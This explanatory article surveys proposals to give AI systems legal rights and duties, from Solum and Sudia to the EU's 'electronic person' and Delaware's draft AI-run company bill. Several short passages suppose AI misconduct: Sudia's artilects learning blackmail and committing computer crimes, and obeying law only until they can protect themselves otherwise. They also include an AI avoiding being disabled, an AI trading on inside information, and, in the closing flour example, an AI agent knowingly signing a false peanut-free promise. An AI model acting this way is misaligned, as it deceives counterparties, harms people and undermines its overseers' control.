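# Legal rights and duties for AI systems: the proposals and the objection that they are impractical

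## What it means for the law to give something rights and duties

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or bear duties in one's own name under a legal system. Human beings, companies, universities and states have it. AI systems are legally property, and the people and companies that own or use them are responsible for what they do. Since at least 1992, lawyers, legislators and AI researchers have proposed making AI systems legal persons, some so that accident victims can collect compensation and others for the sake of the AI systems themselves. Critics object that nobody could run the administration such a law would need, and that the law could not keep pace with what machines can do. The strength of this objection depends on which rights and duties a legislature would give AI systems, and it could give them only a few.

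### Persons, things and companies

Lawyers have long distinguished between subjects and objects of law. A subject, or legal person, holds rights and owes duties. An object, or thing, is something people own, sell and dispute. If someone breaks a baker's oven, the baker can sue him, and if the oven burns a customer, the customer would sue the baker, because the oven is an object and has no rights or duties of its own.

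In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum starts from the jurist John Chipman Gray's classic definition of a person in the technical sense as "a subject of legal rights and duties". This definition does not require a person to be human. Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person, as Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). Natural persons qualify simply by being human. Juridical persons are non-human entities, most familiarly companies, to which the law grants certain rights and duties.

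Suppose the baker registers a company. The company then owns the oven and rents the shop, and its officers sign contracts with the flour mill in its name. The company can sue the mill for delivering bad flour, and a customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf can sue the company. If the company fails, its creditors can take the oven but ordinarily not the baker's house, because company law has a liability shield, a rule that protects the people behind an entity from having to pay its debts.

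A company still lacks many of the legal rights of a human being, such as the rights to vote and marry. Its rights and duties also vary by country. German law has no criminal liability for enterprises, as Turner notes in *Robot Rules* (2019), though many other countries prosecute them. American companies have some constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, while European ones, very roughly speaking, fall outside fundamental rights law. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), therefore describes personhood as a bundle of separable parts. The passive parts require no ability to act, so even a newborn has them, while the active parts require an agent who can make decisions and be held responsible for them.

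| Part of the bundle | Adult | Infant | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making contracts | Yes | Through a representative | Through its officers |
| Suing | Yes | Through a representative | Yes, in the US only with a lawyer |
| Answering for harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Criminal punishment | Yes | No | In many countries, not in Germany |
| Freedom from having an owner | Yes | Yes | No, shareholders own it |

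Scholars disagree about how many rights and duties something needs to be a legal person. On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, which comes in several versions, holding any right or duty may be enough. Kurki thinks this view counts too many things as persons. In an earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. Such an Act might well give the robots a right. But cruelty laws protect dogs in much the same way, and hardly anyone calls a dog a legal person. Slaves in the American South could stand trial and appeal their convictions but remained property for most other purposes.

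Which rights and duties the law gives an AI system matters more than whether it calls the system a person. A legislature could let an AI system hold a bank account and defend a lawsuit without giving it a vote or any protection against deletion. It could also treat the system as its owner's representative without making it a person, so that a contract might not bind the owner when the system exceeded its authority. At present the law treats an investment bank's trading software as a tool, so every trade is the bank's, however little any human had to do with it. Commerce does not require more than this. Chesterman points out that American statutes on electronic transactions already validate contracts that software concludes, without making the software a person.

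### Useful status and deserved status

Legislatures have given personhood to things for two reasons, which Chesterman calls instrumental and inherent. The bakery company is a legal person because that is useful. It keeps the business's debts separate from the baker's and lets the mill deal with one party. Human beings are legal persons because they matter in their own right, although the law was slow to recognize everyone this way. Under English common law, for example, a wife's legal identity was largely absorbed into her husband's.

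Some cases mix the two. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River personhood so that human guardians could protect it, using a legal fiction to preserve something people value for itself. The tests for deserving status are also far from settled. When campaigners sought the release of the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, New York judges accepted that the animals were intelligent but refused them personhood, reasoning that rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants have rights but no duties.

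The distinction matters because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. If the claim is that legal status for AI would be useful, the evidence is whether victims would get paid or contracts would run more smoothly, and the machine's inner life is irrelevant. On Kurki's account, a business partner only needs to be able to rely on the system to adjust its conduct to the contract it has signed. Whether an AI deserves legal status, however, depends almost entirely on whether it has an inner life. Solum warns against inferring one kind of claim from the other. A company's legal right to free speech does not show that it has a moral one, and a moral right does not automatically call for a matching legal right.

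Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Chesterman considers companies a poor precedent because a company is a collection of humans and its decisions can be traced to them, while an AI system is an artifact whose actions even its makers may not understand. The contrast is real but weaker than it looks, because an AI system has owners and programmers much as a company has shareholders and directors, a parallel Solum drew in 1992.

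### Why anyone would extend it to AI

Proposals to give AI systems legal status rest on three main reasons, which call for different parts of the bundle.

The most common reason for giving AI systems legal rights and duties is to close liability gaps, cases where an AI system causes harm and existing rules hold no person responsible. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the programmers' code, the manufacturer's design, the operator's supervision and the system's own learning may all have contributed, and a court may be unable to assign fault to anyone. If the driving system were itself a legal person with money or insurance, the victim's family could sue it. The European Parliament had a similar idea in 2017 when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". For this purpose, an AI system needs a duty to pay damages and the ability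 to own property, so that it can have funds to pay them. Chesterman expects legal personhood to widen the gap instead, because a manufacturer could refer the victim to a machine that owns nothing.

Another reason to give AI systems legal rights and duties is to influence how they behave. An entity that can own things and enforce its contracts has a lawful way to pursue its goals and something to lose by breaking the rules. This applies even if the system does not care about itself. Kurki observes that a system with almost any goal will fail to reach it if someone disables the system, so a system that can work this out has a reason to avoid conduct that would get it disabled.

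The remaining reason is that some AI systems may have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. The relevant rights here are protection from destruction and from ownership. Solum imagines an AI whose lawyer argues that owning it would violate the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have a claim to such protection. Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in any present system and says that granting rights in advance "would mistake eloquence for experience".

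### Solum's trustee

Solum's article made the question concrete by asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who holds property and manages it for the benefit of another. Solum imagined the machine taking over in stages. At first, a program invests the money, sends out the payments and files the tax return while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later, the program proves the better investor, and people setting up trusts instruct the human to follow its advice. Finally, someone names the program itself as trustee to save the human's fee and avoid the risk of embezzlement.

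Solum thought a program could answer for its careless mistakes by buying insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Theft is harder, since insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and no one can jail a program. Solum replied that punishment is partly meant to deter, and a program incapable of stealing doesn't need deterring. He admitted that the matter is unclear if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson.

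The other difficulty was whether an AI could exercise the judgment a trustee needs. Solum borrowed an example from a standard American statement of trust law, in which a will directs a trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, but a revolution follows and the new government repudiates them. A human trustee would stop buying, but a program might continue because the price had fallen. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a widow who needs income now and the heirs who will inherit the capital, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. The terms of the trust could require a human to step in at such moments, but Solum found no category of limited-purpose trustee in the law. Anyone allowed to run the simplest trust may also run the most complicated one. An AI would therefore need general competence, or the law would need a new category. Solum saw advantages in creating one, provided that the AI's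 limits did not leave a trust unable to respond to an unexpected lawsuit.

Doubts about judgment have weakened as AI systems have improved since 1992, but the problem of punishment remains and may get worse, because Solum's answer to it depended on the program being too simple to steal. He concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information.

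### Sudia's synthetic citizen

Frank Sudia, a lawyer who had helped develop standards for digital signatures, drew up a "blueprint for a synthetic citizen" in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects* (2004). An "artilect" is an artificial intellect more capable than a human one. In his plan, the founders set up a company whose main asset is the artilect's code and data. Human officers leave daily business to the artilect, review unusual contracts and approve the budget, and their staff make a backup every night. The humans do less as the artilect grows more competent, and it might first become the company's secretary-treasurer. A legislature then passes a short law allowing the artilect to serve as sole officer and director if it has enough income, passes tests of social and legal competence and obtains a certificate of stability. The artilect then takes over the legal rights that the company already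 had.

Sudia guessed that the first to act would be a tax haven or an American state open to inventive business law, such as Delaware. A 2026 draft bill in Delaware would let an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human direction) manage a company.

The blueprint also contains an early form of the argument from cooperation. Sudia reasoned that because artilects have no bodies, they would depend heavily on the legal and political system to secure their rights and were "likely to become model citizens". An artilect would want courts, police and strong copyright law, because a crooked hosting firm could cut its power, copy its passwords and empty its bank account, and anyone who copied its code could flood the market with rivals and drive down its wages.

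This is a conjecture about motives, and Sudia had no machines to test it on. Sudia also warns that artilects might learn that threats and blackmail work, or commit computer crimes for money. Depending on the law for protection gives a system a reason to obey only while it has no better way to protect itself, and a highly capable system might have one.

### The objection from practicality

The practical objection has two parts, and the administrative one follows from Sudia's list of conditions. Somebody would have to write and mark the competency tests, certify stability, check that each artilect carried insurance or had posted a bond, and register it in every state where it did business. Sudia also foresaw commissions to hear complaints, with power to freeze an artilect's assets or switch it off. There could be a very large number of artilects to administer. Sudia spoke of billions and suggested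 filing them by serial number within a single trust.

Identifying an AI system adds to the work for officials, who would need to know which running copy, or instance, of a model had signed the contract. A company has one entry in a register, but a stored AI model can run as many instances at once, and each begins to diverge from the others as soon as it starts. Turner lists verifiable identification or registration among the helpful features of any such regime, and cites two articles from 1996 that proposed a public registry of AI agents.

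The other half of the objection is that the law moves slowly. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor write in *AI as Legal Persons* that courts are unlikely to grant AI systems personhood without explicit legislation. Each extension of status would therefore have to wait for a legislature. Insurers and standards committees also take time, and Sudia allowed insurers up to ten years. Meanwhile AI systems change, and a statute drafted for one generation of them may take effect only after the next has arrived. Chesterman fears that advanced agents in finance or defence could amplify risks "faster than law can respond", and adds that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on a state able to enforce them.

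## The European Union's "electronic person" and who pays for damage

The best-known attempt to make machines legal persons began as an argument about compensation. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, gave its legal affairs committee a draft report with *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the victim of a faulty product had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer had been careless. Delvaux thought this rule would not work for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Such a robot might injure someone through behaviour it had learned in its owner's house, which no engineer had programmed and nobody could have foreseen.

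The draft listed six options for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study. The last was a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good the damage they caused. Delvaux did not specify the rights, but they might have included a right to earn and keep money. Another option would in effect have allowed this by letting a robot's compensation fund also take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services.

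The full Parliament adopted a more cautious text on 16 February 2017, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's legislative observatory. Paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to consider whether the law should eventually turn the most advanced autonomous robots, if not all robots, into "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The adopted text dropped the earlier version's references to "specific rights" and to the robot's earnings. The sentence about earnings was cut rather clumsily, so that the fund still serves "not only" to cover uninsured damage, but no other purpose is named.

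The Parliament also made a less conspicuous change that bears more directly on who pays. Delvaux's draft had reduced other people's responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. Under the adopted text, greater autonomy instead increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. Members added that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". None of this was law, because the Parliament can ask the Commission to propose legislation but ordinarily cannot propose it itself.

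### Registration, insurance and a fund

The other five options in paragraph 59 all concern money, and together they would have worked roughly as follows. The producer or owner of a care robot insures it, as car owners insure their cars. The maker, programmer, owner or user also pays into a compensation fund, which covers either all smart robots or one category of them, in a single fee at sale or in instalments over the robot's life. The robot has a number in an EU register, where anyone who deals with it can look up the fund, its contributors and the limits of its liability for property damage. After an accident the insurer pays, or the fund does if there is no cover. In return for paying into the fund, contributors could have limited liability.

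Electronic personality would have let a victim sue the robot itself, without first working out which human was at fault, and any damages would have come from the robot's own fund. The insurance, the fund and the register can all exist without electronic personality. A country can require owners to insure their robots and let victims claim on the policy while the robot remains legally a thing, as countries do with cars.

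The Parliament's definition of a smart robot also required "at least a minor physical support", so the scheme would not have covered a trading program or a chatbot. Many of today's AI agents are software without a body, and a legislature that wanted to give them funds would have to decide whether each instance needs its own fund or all instances of a model share one.

### A 500,000-euro accident

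Suppose a care robot drops a patient while lifting her out of bed, and her treatment costs, lost earnings and other damages come to 500,000 euros. The robot's fund holds 100,000 euros. The home-care agency that owns the robot had skipped an inspection and has assets of 200,000 euros. How much compensation the patient gets depends on whom she can sue and whether they have insurance.

| Defendant | What she must prove | Court orders | She receives |
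|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, a solvent company | A defect that caused the fall | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Negligent agency, uninsured | Carelessness that caused the fall | €500,000 | €200,000 |
| Negligent agency, fully insured | Carelessness that caused the fall | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Robot alone, uninsured | That the robot caused the fall | €500,000 | €100,000 |

The claim against the robot is the easiest to prove but recovers the least money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay what a court orders. The robot is judgment-proof for 400,000 of the 500,000 euros and the uninsured agency for 300,000, so the problem is not unique to machines. But a human debtor who cannot pay at once may pay out of later wages. A robot could do this only if the law let it keep its wages, and the Parliament cut the provision that would have allowed that.

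If the patient can sue the robot as well as the maker, she loses nothing from the new status, because she collects 100,000 euros from the fund and the other 400,000 from the maker. She would lose the 400,000 if the robot's liability replaced that of the people behind it. Delvaux's draft considered such a replacement only for property damage. If the robot had burned down a 500,000-euro house, the owner could have claimed no more than the 100,000 in the fund. The adopted resolution keeps this distinction but words it more loosely. It mentions limits for property damage, and for all other damage it asks that the future law "in no way restrict" what victims can recover merely because a machine did the harm. The patient would therefore have kept her full claim if the Commission had followed the Parliament's plan.

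A cap also affects how much the maker spends on preventing accidents. Suppose a better grip sensor costs 2,000 euros per robot and lowers the chance of a 500,000-euro accident over the robot's life from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A maker liable for the whole loss would save 0.005 × 500,000 = 2,500 euros in expected damages, so it has reason to fit the sensor. A maker who can lose only the 100,000 euros in the fund would save 0.005 × 100,000 = 500 euros and has reason to leave it out. Compulsory insurance for the full 500,000 euros would cover the patient's loss whoever the defendant was, but it would give the maker a reason to fit the sensor only if insurers charged less for robots that had one.

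### The open letter of 2018

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, law professors and company heads, urged the Commission to reject the idea, Delcker reported in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018). Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor behind their open letter, told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a Utrecht University research blog post by one of the signatories.

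The signatories denied that self-learning robots would make liability impossible to prove. They attributed that belief to science fiction and to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" (quoted in Gizmodo). They also rejected the models on which a legislature might base a robot's legal status. If the model were the natural person, they argued, the robot would hold human rights such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. The company model, they said, presupposes human beings who represent and direct the company, and a robot has none. Accounts of the letter often give only these two models, but Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, records that the signatories also rejected the Anglo-American trust, which needs a trustee.

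The argument from human rights fails because the law can grant the parts of legal personhood separately, so a robot could be sued without being a citizen. The argument about companies is better because it describes current company law correctly. A legislature could answer it by requiring a human representative for each robot, and Delvaux told Delcker that an electronic person would remain a machine with a human backing it. But this requirement weakens the case for electronic personhood, since a victim who can find the human backer could often sue the backer instead.

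The signatories also called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Cuddy reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. This is the bluntest version of the practical objection, but their reasons had little to do with administration. They thought the new status was unnecessary because the EU's existing civil law could already deal with liability for robots. Evidence that officials could run a register or that insurers could price a policy would therefore not answer their objection.

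RENFORCE describes a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018 where Sybe de Vries raised a more concrete practical doubt, asking whether the EU had the power to create electronic persons. Its treaties let it harmonise national laws where the single market requires this, but an entirely new civil-law status for robots would be hard to justify on that basis. Others doubted whether anyone could say which machines were "autonomous". The Parliament had defined autonomy as taking decisions independently of external control, yet people build every robot, and even a very simple program can count as "taking decisions" if the phrase is read loosely.

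Delvaux replied to the letter within days. Hansens reported in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that, according to Delvaux, the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the consequences of a legal status. Delvaux herself preferred a risk-based approach, in which the person best placed to prevent a harm is held responsible for it. Other defenders compared the status to that of companies. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the status "doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot". Advocates of the status imagined a compulsory insurance scheme, which the robot's accumulated wealth might help to pay for.

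This defence fits the 2017 resolution, which gives robots no rights, better than the 2016 draft, which would have given them some. If an electronic person is only a way to compensate victims, it has to do so better than insurance and a fund would without it. In the care robot example it does not, because every additional euro the patient receives comes from a human, a company or an insurer.

### A separate fund without a separate person

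Opponents of the status had a precedent for a new kind of legal person running out of money. The International Tin Council, set up by a group of governments, ran up large debts trying to control the tin market and could not pay when the price collapsed. Its creditors pursued the member governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims. The creditors had dealt with the Council and not with its members, and the judges found no rule of English or international law that made the members liable for its debts.

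Courts can make a company's owners pay for damage the company caused, but they rarely do, and they have few precedents for a new kind of entity. An electronic person might have nobody behind it to hold liable. A robot that had operated for years without instructions would have no shareholders, and once its fund was empty, a court could not send it to prison or make it apologise in any meaningful way. On this argument, if robots have this status, people will use them to avoid liability, and robots will violate people's rights without anyone being held responsible.

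Pagallo grants that the argument has some strength but thinks it confuses personhood with accountability. The law can treat a robot as a person, as an agent whose dealings create rights and duties, or as a source of damage for which a human is responsible. Roman law treated enslaved people as things, yet they played a large part in commerce. A master could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, which protected the master from ruin and gave the slave's trading partners something to claim against. Pagallo does not suggest reviving the Roman rules, but they show that having a fund does not require legal personhood. A care robot could have a fund and a registration number while remaining property.

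This shows that money can be set aside for robots' victims without making robots legal persons. The judgment-proof problem remains, because the money set aside may not cover the damage. A creditor who could reach only the *peculium* was in the same position as a patient who can reach only the 100,000-euro fund, and the same question arises for companies run by AI agents.

Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, a 2018 conference paper, asked what would have to be true before the status made sense. They named five conditions:

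- **Technological.** Someone must be able to say where one AI system ends and another begins, although its hardware and software may be spread over many places and depend on other systems.
- **Economic.** If the status is supposed to bring innovation and growth, its supporters must show who gains, how society benefits and what the side effects are.
- **Legal.** There must be evidence that existing law is insufficient, and safeguards to stop powerful interests from abusing the new status.
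- **Moral.** The system must be able to suffer in some form and to reason about its own existence and duties.
- **Social.** It must be possible to assess the concerns that would arise from AI systems indistinguishable from humans. Zevenbergen and colleagues name this condition at the outset but never develop it.

Zevenbergen and colleagues concluded that none of the conditions they examined was met or soon would be. The moral condition seems out of place in a compensation scheme. They say that companies can suffer financially, but a robot with a fund can lose money too. Their remark that an AI system cannot engage with a plaintiff to reach a settlement is also out of date, since language models now negotiate and draft legal documents. The technological condition has held up better, because a single stored model may now run as thousands of instances.

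On the legal condition, Zevenbergen and colleagues had specific alternatives in mind. In many jurisdictions, the patient could win against the maker by showing that the robot was less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect, without having to locate the fault. The maker, having paid her, could then sue the software developer, and the two companies would be far better equipped than she was to find out what went wrong. A legislature could also make owners liable for their robots as they are for their animals, or as employers are for their staff. Product liability generally does not cover software that loses its clients' money, but a legislature could declare some uses so hazardous that whoever chose to deploy the system must pay even if they were careful. Under all these rules, the victim can claim from someone who may have money. Zevenbergen and colleagues also feared that moving liability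 to the machine would discourage makers from testing it properly, which is the problem of the 2,000-euro sensor.

### How the EU dropped the idea

The Commission never took up the proposal. Pagallo points out that its announcement on AI of 25 April 2018 did not mention electronic personhood and instead promised guidance on the product liability directive. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the Commission, responded in detail in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The experts found it "not necessary to give devices or autonomous systems a legal personality", because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm.

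They did not share the open letter's confidence in existing law. They thought it gave victims basic protection, but that complexity, self-learning and later updates could leave some people without the compensation they should get. They proposed changing who has to prove what. If the patient could prove the robot's defect only at disproportionate cost, the producer would have to prove that there was none. Producers would build logs into their machines where appropriate, and if the relevant log was missing, the court would presume whatever the patient had needed the log to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. If several firms jointly supplied the robot, its software and its online service, and the patient could not tell which of them had caused her fall, each would be liable for the full amount.

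The experts also proposed that an agency using a robot in place of a nurse be liable for the robot as it would have been for the nurse. Someone who ran a risky machine in a public place would be liable even without fault. The experts recommended compulsory insurance, especially where harm was likely to be frequent or severe and the operator probably could not pay, and compensation funds for victims who could not collect on valid claims. Insurance and compensation funds address the judgment-proof problem directly, and the Parliament had listed both alongside the electronic person.

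In October 2020 the European Parliament abandoned its own idea of an "electronic person" by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can still make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable for it. Such cases had led Delvaux to propose a new kind of defendant in 2016, but the Parliament now thought existing defendants were sufficient.

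The lawyers Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that the Parliament's reversal was a mistake, and framed the choice as one between new law and patches on existing legal tools. The EU chose patches. One of the main ones was an AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It would have helped victims to prove fault in national courts, for example by presuming in certain cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in its work programme for 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, attributes the withdrawal to limited agreement among member states and to resistance from companies that feared lawsuits and constraints on innovation. Civil society groups protested in an *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) that the decision left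 legal gaps, and asked the Commission to start preparing new rules at once.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not fill those gaps. To prevent harm, it sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the companies that build and use them. It does not make any AI system a legal person or give an injured patient her own claim for damages.

The 2024 product liability directive gives victims a right to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, nearly ten years after the resolution on electronic persons, while the 1985 rules still govern robots sold earlier. In 2020 the Parliament had asked the Commission to clarify whether digital content counts as a product. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it comes inside a robot or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that developers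 supply outside any commercial activity. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale, which was Delvaux's original worry. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

If the care agency buys its robot after that date, the patient has a better claim against the maker than under the 1985 directive, but her claim against the agency still depends on national law. The new directive covers injury and damage to property and data, so it would not help a man whose AI agent lost his savings in bad trades. It also does not require makers to carry insurance. If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, it allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes, so a country can set up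 a fund like the one the Parliament described in 2017 without creating electronic persons.

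## Companies run by AI agents

An AI system can also use rights that a company already holds. If an AI agent makes a company's decisions, the company can buy property, sign contracts and go to court as the agent decides, and no legislature has to create a new kind of legal person. Sudia's artilect was to rise this way, from assistant to sole director. A modest version already exists at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna sets the shop's prices, chooses its stock and hires its staff, as Quinn reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

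### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, worked out how far existing American law would let this go in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). He used the limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, decide in a private contract how the company will make its decisions. The statutes leave the terms of this operating agreement almost entirely to the members. Bayern's scheme has four steps:

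1. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The company would then go on trading without a human owner. The program would have no rights, but the company would have them and would follow the program's decisions. For most commercial purposes, this has the same effect as giving the program rights.

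Only the last step, the founder's withdrawal, is seriously in doubt. The model LLC statute that many states have copied dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, as she can most others, and that if she could not, two LLCs could become each other's members. A judge might reply that the 90 days are meant to let a company find a new member, and refuse to recognise a company designed never to have one. Even then, the scheme would lose little, because a founder who stays on as a member and never interferes leaves the program with the same control, although she can take it back.

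In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. An algorithm that controls a company can trade under the company's name without the people it deals with ever learning that no human is in charge. LoPucki expected such companies to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where algorithms have their greatest advantage over human managers. He also doubted that governments could stop them. Algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and American states do not know who controls the companies they charter. If one state banned algorithmic control, a company could quickly move to another, and states compete to charter companies.

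This was a forecast, and since 2018 AI agents have become far more able to run a business than anything LoPucki could have examined. But the gap in the records is real, because the certificate that creates an ordinary Delaware LLC does not have to name any members.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science* in 2023, Daniel Gervais and John Nay also thought that the law of several states did not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge, but they wanted to make use of this because a company gives victims and regulators something to act against. In an article for Technical.ly, they pointed out that courts could order an AI-run LLC to pay damages or to stop what it was doing. Its trading partners would expect it to carry liability insurance, so an agent responsible for keeping the company insured would have a reason to learn the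 law and obey it. The argument applies to companies that register honestly and keep some money, but the criminals LoPucki had in mind would do neither.

### Getting into Delaware's sandbox

Nay is also the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI agents for legal and compliance work, and by 2026 he was helping Delaware turn the idea into a statute. The state had begun in June 2025, when its legislature passed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial under special rules. The governor signed the resolution on 23 July, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, formed her own group to work on the sandbox's structure, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). Governor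 Matt Meyer answered "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted in April 2026 that a state should let anyone form a company from an AI agent and a digital currency, according to Spotlight Delaware.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), an entity whose business an AI agent manages. Each AIC would have exactly one member, which owns it and must keep it funded. The draft allows the member to be an individual, but only entities organised in Delaware may apply to join the trial sandbox. During the trial, an individual who wanted an AIC would therefore have to form an LLC first and make the LLC the member.

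The applicant describes the business, its risks to customers and outsiders, and its plan for closing down. It also proves that it has enough capital, swears that it can terminate the agent, and lists the state laws and licences from which it wants an exemption. Exemptions cannot cover criminal or consumer-protection laws, and an agency can veto an exemption from any rule it enforces. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not predict what businesses would ask for.

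A committee with ten votes decides each application. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two of its members. The other members are the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the head of the AI Commission, and two lawyers and two AI specialists whom the governor chooses. The Secretary's office reviews an application within ten business days, and the committee normally rules within 30 days of filing. Nobody can appeal the decision. Each new line of business needs its own application, which is manageable for a few dozen companies but not for millions.

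After getting approval, the applicant creates the AIC by filing a certificate that names the AIC, its member and its purpose, and states that an AI agent runs the business. The member must then put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", meaning that it can pay its debts as they fall due and has enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would set the minimum. An AIC could buy insurance, but the draft does not require it, unlike the scheme the European Parliament outlined in 2017. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for firms that insure company directors.

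### What the agent could do

The agent would manage the AIC for any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware law already bars ordinary corporations from banking, which mainly covers taking deposits, so an AIC could still lend money or trade shares. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company". Asked whether that included a small nuclear power plant, he agreed that it did but doubted that any company would try it.

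The draft is narrower than this in two ways. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. Read literally, this definition would let an AIC sell flour to a bakery company but not run a shop like Andon Market. The agent also could not start a lawsuit, because only the member may sue in the AIC's name. By contrast, Zeberkiewicz said that agents might file lawsuits, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

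The agent has its own duties to follow the operating agreement and document every action in a signed record. The draft also counts it as a "person" where the word refers to the AIC's manager. On the broadest version of what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, that might be enough to make the agent a legal person. But the agent owns nothing and the draft sets no penalty for it, so in practice the rights and debts all belong to the company.

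This also removes much of the difficulty of identifying AI systems. Officials would register the company rather than the model, and the AIC would be responsible for a contract no matter which instance signed it. The member could retrain the agent without telling the state, and would have to amend the operating agreement only if its summary of the agent's abilities became inaccurate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a similar "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run.

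Each test may last up to 24 months, and the sandbox as a whole may last up to 30 months. The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC or order its dissolution at once if there are reasonable grounds to think it has broken the law, operated outside its approved business or harmed the state's residents. The member can appeal to the committee, but cannot appeal the committee's decision to a court under the state's administrative procedure law.

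### A contract for flour

A grain wholesaler, itself an LLC, might form an AIC to sell flour to commercial bakeries. The wholesaler would put in $300,000 in cash, where the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000.

The agent finds a bakery company that wants to buy. Before they deal, the AIC must tell the bakery who the member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. If the bakery goes ahead, it accepts that any dispute will go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which sits without a jury. The agent signs a contract promising that the flour contains no peanut, and records the signature, but its files include a laboratory report showing traces of peanut in that batch. The bakery learns this after the bread has reached the shops, and the recall and lost orders cost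 it 900,000 dollars.

The bakery complains to the Secretary of State, who suspends the AIC. The bakery then sues. The broken promise is enough for a contract claim, but to prove fraud as well, the bakery would normally have to show what someone knew and intended, which is difficult when the actor is software. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its training, so both are presumed to have known about the report. It also presumes that the agent intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions make fraud easier for victims to prove. The court orders the AIC to pay $900,000, but the AIC has only $300,000, so the bakery cannot collect the rest.

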